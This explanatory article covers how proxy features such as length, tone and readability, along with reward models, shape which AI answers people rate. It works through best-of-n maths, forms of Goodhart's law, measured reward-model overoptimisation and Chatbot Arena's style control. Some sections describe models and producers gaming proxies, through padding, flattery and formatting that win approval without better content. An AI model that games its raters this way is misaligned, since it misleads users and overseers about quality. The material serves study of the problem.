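# Ranking AI outputs by proxy features such as length, sentiment and readability before people rate them

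## How AI outputs reach human raters

Ranking AI outputs by proxy features means ordering them, or discarding some, by a property that a computer can easily measure, such as word count, positive tone or a readability score, before any person judges how good they are. This property, the proxy feature, stands in for the target quality, which is what the people running the ranking want, such as a correct answer or one that a large panel of readers would rate highly. Chatbot developers rank this way when they pick one of several drafts to show a user and when they assemble training data for the next model.

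Producers, which may be models, versions of a model or people, write outputs in response to a request. These outputs form the candidate pool. A program scores each candidate on the proxy feature, and a selection rule, such as keeping the top one or dropping everything below a cut-off, decides which candidates go to the raters. Raters are people who score outputs or choose between them, and a language model that does the same job is called a model judge. Developers then use the raters' verdicts to rank the producers or train new ones, which write the outputs for the next pool.

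The rating step is easiest to see on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, whose design Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The designers chose pairwise votes because they doubted that so many strangers could share one scoring rubric.

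Volunteers in the Community Notes programme on the social network X write short notes correcting misleading posts. X displays a note publicly only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful. Since late 2025, AI accounts have also written notes, which go to the same human raters. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts.

### Filtering, ranking and training

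Developers use proxies in three ways, which differ in how much they change what a rater sees. Filtering, which changes it the least, discards outputs that score below a threshold but does not rank the rest, so a rater may still see a wide range of them.

Systems that rank candidate outputs often keep only the top one. In best-of-n, a model generates n answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on a single query, often rely on related techniques.

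The same scores can produce different training sets, depending on the selection rule. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. If the developer keeps the best answer to every prompt, all five prompts are represented. If the developer keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, the set includes two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. A model trained on the second set is not trained on the fifth prompt, which may simply have been the hardest.

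Training on a proxy changes the model itself, so it writes more of what the proxy scores highly. A rater who reads its answers cannot tell that any selection took place. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so the old mix of answers returns when the developer stops using the proxy. Rejection sampling combines the two uses. The developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on them.

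### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

Besides hand-picked proxies such as word count, most chatbot developers rely on a trained one, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people will like the answer. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

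To turn a human choice into a number, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item *i* a score *r*ᵢ and sets the chance that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If one answer scores 2.0 and another 1.0, the chance that a rater picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 2 raises the chance to 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

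Training a reward model reverses this calculation, using raters' known choices to find the scores. For each pair, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose and uses its negative logarithm as the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the model gave one answer a probability of 73%, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose that answer and about 1.31 when the rater chose the other. In the second case, the correction moves the two scores closer together. After many thousands of pairs, the scores reproduce the raters' choices about as well as the model allows. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, describes a reward model of this kind, built on a 72-billion-parameter language model, and calls its score a "proxy metric" for quality.

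Chatbot Arena applies the same formula to whole models instead of single answers. A model's score is the number that best accounts for its wins and losses against all the others.

This formula has two limits. A chosen answer is only better than the alternative the rater saw, and both may be wrong. The formula also has no term for why an answer won, so an answer that won by being longer earns the same credit as one that won by being right. If longer answers keep winning, the reward model will learn to give length a higher score. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) name lists, bold text, links and emojis among the other features that raters and reward models favour. They add the contrastive phrase "rather than", which computational linguists used seven times as often in 2026 papers as in 2019 ones. They suggest that a rater who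 sees one response can give credit for the phrase, while its drawbacks appear only over a whole text. This explanation is a conjecture, though raters in open preference datasets do favour the phrase.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of proxy affects people's votes, using nine reward models as the proxies. They had one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, or 128,000 answers in total. Each reward model picked out preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the base model on each set of picks, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They entered the trained copies in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

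The copies differed only in the reward model behind their training data. Their scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means the best copy should beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The unaltered base model scored 1178. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below it, within the margin of error, so training produced no measurable gain in approval for those four.

### Why developers use proxies

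Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of the same judgement from a language model at less than a cent. Finding the best of 16 answers by pairwise comparison takes at least 15 comparisons. For the 8,000 prompts that Frick and colleagues used, that comes to at least 120,000 comparisons, which would cost $120,000 at the bottom of Lambert's range with one rater per pair.

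*AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of chat models from the GPT-4 era, shows the drawbacks of cheaper raters by comparing figures for crowdworkers, a GPT-4 judge and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Rater | Cost per 1,000 judgements | Time per 1,000 judgements | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $300 | about 10 hours | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 judge | $13.60 | about 24 minutes | 69.2% |
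| Always pick the longer answer | $0 | none | 62.2% |

GPT-4 predicts the human majority better than a single crowdworker does. The crowdworker figure compares one person's choice with the majority of three others, and people often disagree. GPT-4's judgements are more consistent, which helps it on this measure even where its preferences differ from people's. The last row is more troubling, because a rule that ignores the content of the outputs comes within four percentage points of a person.

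Frick and colleagues found that on difficult prompts, a baseline that scores answers by length alone matched human votes 59.8% of the time, while a reward model with 340 billion parameters matched them 59.3% of the time. When the task was to pick out correct answers, the length baseline averaged 0.46 and the reward model 0.61. A developer who checked both proxies only against votes would have had no reason to choose the larger one. Agreement with raters is therefore weak evidence that a proxy tracks correctness. Even a proxy that matches well can become less accurate once a developer optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

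### Four answers about a liver test

Suppose a patient writes that a blood test found ALT, a liver enzyme, at twice the upper limit of normal, and asks what this means. Four producers reply. Their answers are invented and much shorter than a chatbot's, but they are complete, so anyone can check the scores.

| Answer | Text | Words | Positive words | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with lists | Many things can raise liver enzymes: fatty liver disease, alcohol, viral hepatitis, autoimmune disease, strenuous exercise, and medicines such as statins or paracetamol. Your doctor may suggest: a repeat blood test, a hepatitis test, an ultrasound scan, and a review of your medicines. Until then: avoid alcohol, keep a healthy weight, and tell your doctor about any supplements. | **58** | 1 | 33 |
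| Brief and cheerful | Great news: this is common and often harmless! Stay positive, enjoy your week, and all will be fine. | 18 | **5** | 85 |
| Short plain sentences | Your liver cells may be under strain. Fat, drink or some pills can cause this. So can a virus. One test can't tell you which. Ask your doctor when to test again. | 32 | 0 | **103** |
| Exact but dry | A result at twice the upper limit of normal indicates mild injury to liver cells without identifying the cause. Assessment includes an alcohol and medication history, hepatitis serology and an abdominal ultrasound. | 32 | 0 | 13 |

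The patient would see the items in the long answer as bullet points. The count of positive words is a crude sentiment score. The cheerful answer scores five, for "great", "harmless", "positive", "enjoy" and "fine", and the long answer scores one, for "healthy". Reading ease is the Flesch score, which starts at 206.835 and subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. A higher score means the text is easier to read. The plain answer has 32 words, 5 sentences and 37 syllables, so its score is 206.8 − 6.5 − 97.8, or about 103.

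Word count ranks the long answer first, sentiment the cheerful one, and reading ease the plain one. None of them ranks the exact answer first, although a doctor might well choose it. The cheerful answer is the only one of the four that mentions no further test. The plain and exact answers both have 32 words, so word count cannot separate them, but reading ease ranks them first and last.

What the patient sees also depends on how the developer uses the score. A filter that requires a reading ease of at least 30 removes the exact answer before anyone reads it, while the long answer barely passes. Best-of-n selection on sentiment shows the patient only the cheerful answer. If the developer trains on word count, the long answer becomes the preferred example in every pair, and the model starts to favour long lists for later patients too, whatever they ask.

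Suppose the patient gets the cheerful answer and has to rate it. The answer is friendly, clear and reassuring, and the patient can't tell from it that the other answers recommended more tests. The patient could honestly rate it highly because of how it felt to read, but that rating would be a poor measure of its quality.

Real systems raise the same questions on a larger scale. The first is which outputs a given proxy ranks high and which it ranks low. The second is whether ratings still reflect the target quality when raters see only the selected outputs, or whether the selection favors answers that people rate more highly than they should. The third is how much both results change when doctors do the rating instead of patients, or when every answer in the pool comes from a model that already writes at length.

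## What selecting on a proxy does to the pool

Suppose the patient's chatbot writes 16 answers about the liver test instead of four, and the developer shows only the one with the highest proxy score. How much better that answer is than a random one depends on how closely the proxy follows quality. A simple model predicts the size of the improvement, but a small change to the model can make the selected answer worse than a random one.

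### Best-of-n in the simplest case

Assume that proxy score and quality are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve across the pool, and average quality rises in a straight line with the proxy score. Measure both in standard deviations from the pool's average. The slope of the line is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for a useless proxy and 1 for a perfect one. An output's quality *Q* splits into a part that the proxy score *R* predicts and a remainder *E*, which averages zero and is independent of *R*:

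$$Q = \rho R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

Best-of-n chooses by *R* alone, so the winner's remainder still averages zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ × *m*ₙ, where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16, *m*ₙ is about 1.77. With ρ = 0.3, the answer the patient sees is on average 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 1.77 for a perfect proxy. An answer 0.53 standard deviations above average beats about 70% of the pool.

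The same arithmetic applies to every other feature of the answers, using that feature's correlation with the proxy. If flattery correlates with the proxy at 0.6, the winner is on average 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations more flattering than a random answer. This is twice the gain in quality, and it can happen even if flattery and quality are unrelated. Writing more drafts raises *m*ₙ, which multiplies both gains, so the ratio stays at two to one unless the developer changes the proxy.

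More drafts also bring diminishing returns, since *m*ₙ grows roughly as √(2 ln n) for large n. Generating 16 times as many drafts, 256 instead of 16, raises *m*ₙ from 1.77 to 2.83. Improving the proxy often takes fewer resources than generating more drafts. With ρ = 0.6, three drafts give a gain of 0.51, almost as much as 16 drafts give with ρ = 0.3.

To compare best-of-n with other kinds of selection, researchers convert n into a KL divergence from the original pool. Let *u* be the share of the pool that an output outscores on the proxy. The winner is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a random output to have that value of *u*. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

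$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result depends only on n, whichever proxy does the ranking, as long as no two outputs tie.

### When more selection lowers quality

If expected quality rises in a straight line with the proxy score, selecting harder always helps a little. Many features probably don't behave that way at the extremes, since a reply can be too long or too cheerful. For example, the expected quality of an output with proxy score *r* might be 0.5*r* − 0.15*r*². Near the pool's average, expected quality then rises by about half a unit per unit of proxy score. The gain shrinks as the score rises and reaches zero at *r* = 1.67, beyond which higher scores mean lower expected quality.

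The gain from selection now depends on the winners' average *r* and average *r*². For n = 16, these are 1.77 and 3.41, compared with 0 and 1 in the whole pool. The gain is 0.5 × 1.77 − 0.15 × (3.41 − 1), or about 0.52. The table compares this gain with the one from the straight line 0.5*r*.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average proxy score | Quality gain, straight line | Quality gain, curve |
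|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 | **0.52** |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.34 |

With the curve, 256 drafts give a worse answer than four do and take 64 times as much compute to generate. The winner's proxy score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady improvement. A small trial won't reveal the problem either, because the two columns are equal at n = 2. The problem can occur even when the proxy correlates strongly with quality. If only *r* affected quality here, the proxy and quality would correlate at 0.92 across the pool.

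### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, which often occur together.

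In the linear, or regressional, case, the proxy score contains some noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for noise that happened to be high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the effect for a proxy that equals quality plus independent normal noise. An output that scores *x* points above average is on average only *x* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points better than average. That fraction equals ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and quality. With ρ = 0.3 it is 0.09, so an output that scores 10 points above average is on average 0.9 points better.

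*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a score. The discount corrects the estimate of an output's quality, but if the noise is equally large for every output, it doesn't change which one is chosen, because all the scores shrink by the same factor. Whether this counts as Goodhart's law is debatable, since higher scores still mean higher quality.

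In the extremal form, selection pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as in the curved case. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns to score longer answers higher without limit. Past some length, longer answers stop being better, but the model has no data from which to learn this.

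The causal form depends on how the developer uses the proxy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, describe it as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal, so changing one may not change the other. Among answers doctors have already written, the longer ones may be better because doctors who know more have more to say. If so, picking the longest answer works fairly well. Telling a doctor to write 300 words instead of 100 adds length without adding knowledge, and training a model on word count has much the same effect.

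Adversarial Goodhart requires a producer with goals of its own, such as a company that learns which features score well on a leaderboard and trains its models to produce them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for more capable models.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The effect of selecting on a proxy depends largely on how large the proxy's worst errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that an answer usually has to be good, as well as have an error in its favor, to get a very high score. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, huge ones are much more common, and a single error can be enough to rank an answer first.

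As a crude example, suppose a proxy measures quality perfectly, except that a bug adds 10 standard deviations to the scores of a random 1% of answers. A pool of 16 answers contains at least one inflated score 15% of the time, and a pool of 256 contains one 92% of the time. Whenever this happens, an answer with an inflated score ranks first. On average, the top-ranked answer is better than a random one by about 1.5 standard deviations in a pool of 16 and about 0.8 in a pool of 256.

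*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses proxies that equal the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only what the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. According to the title of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which the 2025 paper cites, a KL penalty does not fix heavy-tailed errors in a reward. The penalty fails because a model can move a small share of its probability onto outputs with enormous errors, which barely changes its KL divergence but greatly raises its average score.

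Developers rarely know how heavy the tail of a proxy's errors is, and the extreme errors they would need to examine are rare by definition. The easiest check is probably to read the few highest-scoring outputs in a large pool.

### Measured over-optimisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly, and varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As they relaxed the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

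Human comparisons cost too much to trace such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each one. The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Writing *K* for the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain:

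$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \alpha\sqrt{K} - \beta K \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta \ln\sqrt{K})$$

For best-of-n, the gain peaks where √*K* = α/2β and disappears where √*K* = α/β, where *K* is the KL divergence. A developer who reaches four times the ideal KL divergence therefore ends up back at the starting quality. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

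Gao and colleagues attribute α mainly to regressional effects and β mainly to extremal ones. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion left the peak at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had only the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same result, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

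Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons *k* times during reinforcement learning adds β√*K* ln *k* to the final gain. This improvement comes from reducing extremal errors, while regressional errors remain.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used a model in place of people. The curves show the damage when a proxy departs from the gold model, but not the damage when raters approve of bad answers. Stiennon's curve also leaves out the second kind, because it measures quality by raters' preferences.

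In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which need no separate reward model. They measured quality by win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length penalty did not remove the decline in win rate.

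Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They model outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. If a developer has *M* comparisons and a share *p* of all possible outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

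The *K* in this formula limits how far selection can move the pool. The other term limits how much can be learned from the comparisons about which outputs are good. Once *K* exceeds that term, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and only increases the risk of exploiting errors in the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the gain, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*), and choosing the best n up to 8,192 each time. For their smallest proxy, the peak gain closely followed √(ln *M*) (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form remains open, but growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly (0.571). This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a proxy with more labels, because multiplying the data by 500 raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40%. They have not yet tested the law on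 human preferences.

### Forecasting the gain before optimising

Gao's curves describe over-optimisation after it has happened. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) presents a method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), which tries to predict the gain in advance from a few hundred outputs, each rated by at least two people.

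PACE models gentle selection by multiplying each output's probability by e^(*tr*), where *r* is its proxy score, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Raising *t* gradually shifts weight towards high-scoring outputs. If *d* is the resulting KL divergence, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

The coefficient *A* measures how well the proxy aligns with quality. It equals √2 times the correlation between the two, times the standard deviation of quality. The coefficient *B* measures how the curve bends. It equals E[*qz*²] − ⅔ E[*qz*] E[*z*³], where *z* is the standardised proxy score, *q* is quality minus its average, and E denotes an average. The second term corrects for skew in the proxy scores. A positive *A* with a negative *B* means the gain has begun to level off.

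For the curve 0.5*r* − 0.15*r*², *A* is 0.71 and *B* is −0.30. At *d* = 0.10, the first term is 0.22 and the second is −0.03, for a gain of 0.19. The formula has the same form as Gao's for best-of-n, but Choi and colleagues derive it mathematically for small *d* and make no claims about strong selection.

The researchers tested the forecasts on existing ratings of summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT MQM) and stories (OpenMEVA-MAGS). One person's ratings served as the proxy, and the average of the other raters' scores served as the target quality. Another test used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. In each test, they estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits.

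The table compares PACE with three baselines: *A* alone, a prediction of no gain, and a reliability baseline, which uses only how much the proxy scores and the human scores vary, not whether they agree. It gives the average gain at *d* = 0.10 and the average error of each forecast. The rows use different rating scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The error of predicting no gain equals the gain.

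| Outputs and proxy | Actual gain | Error with *A* and *B* | Error with *A* alone | Error of reliability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | **0.017** | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | **0.012** | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | **0.085** | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | **0.015** | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The reliability baseline does worst with GPT-4o, where its error is more than twice the gain. Consistent ratings do not show that a proxy agrees with them. The bend, *B*, matters less than the alignment. It typically contributes between 1% and 13% of the forecast, and for a quarter to a half of the splits the researchers could not rule out that it was zero. Simpler methods, such as fitting a rising curve of quality against proxy score, predicted about as well as PACE, but PACE has the advantage of summarising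 a proxy's effect in two numbers.

The test was also fairly easy because both groups of outputs could share prompts and producers. Coefficients from one dataset predicted the gain on another better than a forecast of no gain did, but using ratings from the new dataset improved the predictions every time.

Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to *d* = 0.10, which is very weak selection. Best-of-n with n = 2 has a KL divergence of 0.19, and only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within the tested range. The patient's developer therefore can't use PACE to predict the effect of selecting from 16 drafts. To stay within the range, the developer could show the better of two drafts half the time and a random draft otherwise, which has a KL divergence of about 0.04.

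Actual training also falls short of the ideal. Choi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 968 pairs of answers picked by a reward model. At an average KL divergence of 0.04, the trained model gained 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have given. The researchers inferred this gain from how the trained model reweighted 32 fixed answers per prompt. A second reward model scored those answers, not people, so the result is weak evidence of how much raters would have noticed.

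### Proxies that leave features out

A proxy may also fail to measure part of quality. Word count, for example, doesn't capture whether an answer about a liver test is correct. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes and a machine that maximises a proxy covering only some of them. Resources in the model are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another.

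"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the machine could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy score, so the machine had not reached a final state.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the designers have the machine maximize only revenue and engagement quality, equally weighted, it raises both to about 7.1. If the minimum for the other two attributes is zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and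 the total falls to 14.1.

A further theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of total value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set, so that no attribute can grow without limit while total value stays that high. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

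Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one respect it is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss when the minimums are not low. For example, compactness holds when two attributes, *x* and *y*, cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If total value is *x* + *y*, maximising *x* alone gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. A person who starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, but one who starts at (2, 2) gains slightly.

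In another respect the condition is too strong. It excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, but a proxy can do harm even when value has such a limit. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they started.

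This condition is much easier to apply to AI outputs. Suppose a chatbot's answers about liver tests usually mention follow-up tests, and no amount of cheerfulness could make up for leaving them out. Then Actual Balance holds for a proxy based on tone, and a developer can see this without measuring quality on a numerical scale. But the theorem describes only the end of the process. Best-of-n usually stops well short of it because it can pick only from answers the model has written, though training can go further.

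Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most and least at that moment. Neth objects that this requires measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place. A more modest strategy is to stop optimising when quality starts to fall, but this works only if someone notices the decline, which the proxy score doesn't show.

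### Why the proxy looks weaker among selected outputs

A proxy correlates less with quality among the outputs that survive selection than in the whole pool, even when the selection works as intended. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height predicts basketball ability better in the general population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Likewise, outputs selected on a proxy have similar proxy scores, while everything else that affects quality varies as much as before.

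In the straight-line case, suppose selection reduces the standard deviation of the proxy to a fraction *s* of its original value. The correlation among the selected outputs is then

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2 s^2}}$$

For the winners of best-of-16 across many prompts, *s* is about 0.54. A proxy whose correlation with quality is 0.6 in the whole pool has a correlation of about 0.38 among the winners, and a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.17. In the curved case with 64 drafts, the correlation among the winners also becomes negative, because the typical winner's proxy score is well past the point where quality peaks.

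A developer who collects ratings only on the answers that users saw can misjudge the proxy. A useful proxy may correlate weakly with ratings among those answers because selection has already removed the low-scoring ones, and replacing it would make the answers worse. A strong correlation in the original pool is also little evidence that selecting harder will help. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs ratings of both the selected answers and a random sample from the pool before selection.

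## Length

The preferred answer tends to be the longer one in preference data from very different sources. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer in a pair was longer 56% of the time when people compared answers to general questions, 60% when preferences came from upvotes on technical forums, and 63% when researchers had prompted a model for one helpful and one unhelpful answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose users compare two answers during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other (a token is a word or part of one) won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

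Whether ranking by length gives users better answers depends on why raters favour the long ones.

### Why longer answers win approval

A longer answer may contain more information. The long answer about the liver test names six possible causes and four next steps, while the plain answer names four causes and one next step. A patient who prefers the long answer for that reason is responding to its quality.

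Readers may also take length as a sign of effort. This is often right for human writers, but a language model can produce 500 words in seconds whether or not it has any useful information.

Alternatively, a long answer may only look thorough. A patient who skims a page of bullet points may assume, without checking any of them, that they cover everything.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could pad the plain answer to 58 words without adding any facts. If raters prefer the padded version, content can't be the reason. The researcher could also trim the long answer while keeping every cause and test. If length helps only because it adds content, the trimmed version should be rated just as highly. To isolate effort, the researcher could show the same text after a short wait and after a long one. Raters who have to check each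 claim should be less influenced by the appearance of thoroughness but still reward real content.

Most of the evidence comes from votes people had already cast, which makes it harder to interpret. For example, Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after controlling for length and formatting. It suggests that people associate a wait with deeper thinking, but cautions that its statistical model may omit other causes. Another cause could be that slower answers do involve more thinking. Versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not on easier ones.

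### Style control

In August 2024, the researchers behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. Their method, style control, appears in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the site. It adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that model *A* beats model *B* becomes

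$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each β is the strength of a model, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight of that difference in the votes. The calculation finds the βs and γs that together best account for the votes. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β.

The differences are relative. For length, LMSYS first calculated *z* as the length of *A*'s answer minus the length of *B*'s, divided by the sum of the two. A gap of 20 tokens is a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The long and plain answers about the liver test, with 58 and 32 words, differ by 0.29. LMSYS then normalised the differences to make their coefficients comparable, and ran the calculation with different sets of features.

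| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | **0.249** | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. This advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena scale, roughly the gap between the best and worst of Frick and colleagues' nine trained copies. A one-unit difference in lists gives a win rate of only 50.8%.

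Adding length to the model reduces the formatting coefficients by 45% to 72%, while adding formatting hardly changes the length coefficient. Answers with many lists and headers tend to be long, so a model without a length term counts part of the effect of length as formatting.

As an example of the correction, suppose *B* beats *A* in 60% of votes and *B*'s answers are typically one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.405 in the exponent. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, leaving 0.156 as the difference in strength. If the answers were equally long, *B* should win about 54% of votes.

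This works only because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. If *B* always wrote one unit more than *A*, and they were the only two models, it would be impossible to tell from the votes how much of *B*'s advantage came from length.

### How the rankings moved

Style control changed the overall ranking of August 2024 considerably. Several models share a rank because their scores were too close to separate.

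| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | **11** |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | **18** |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | **10** |

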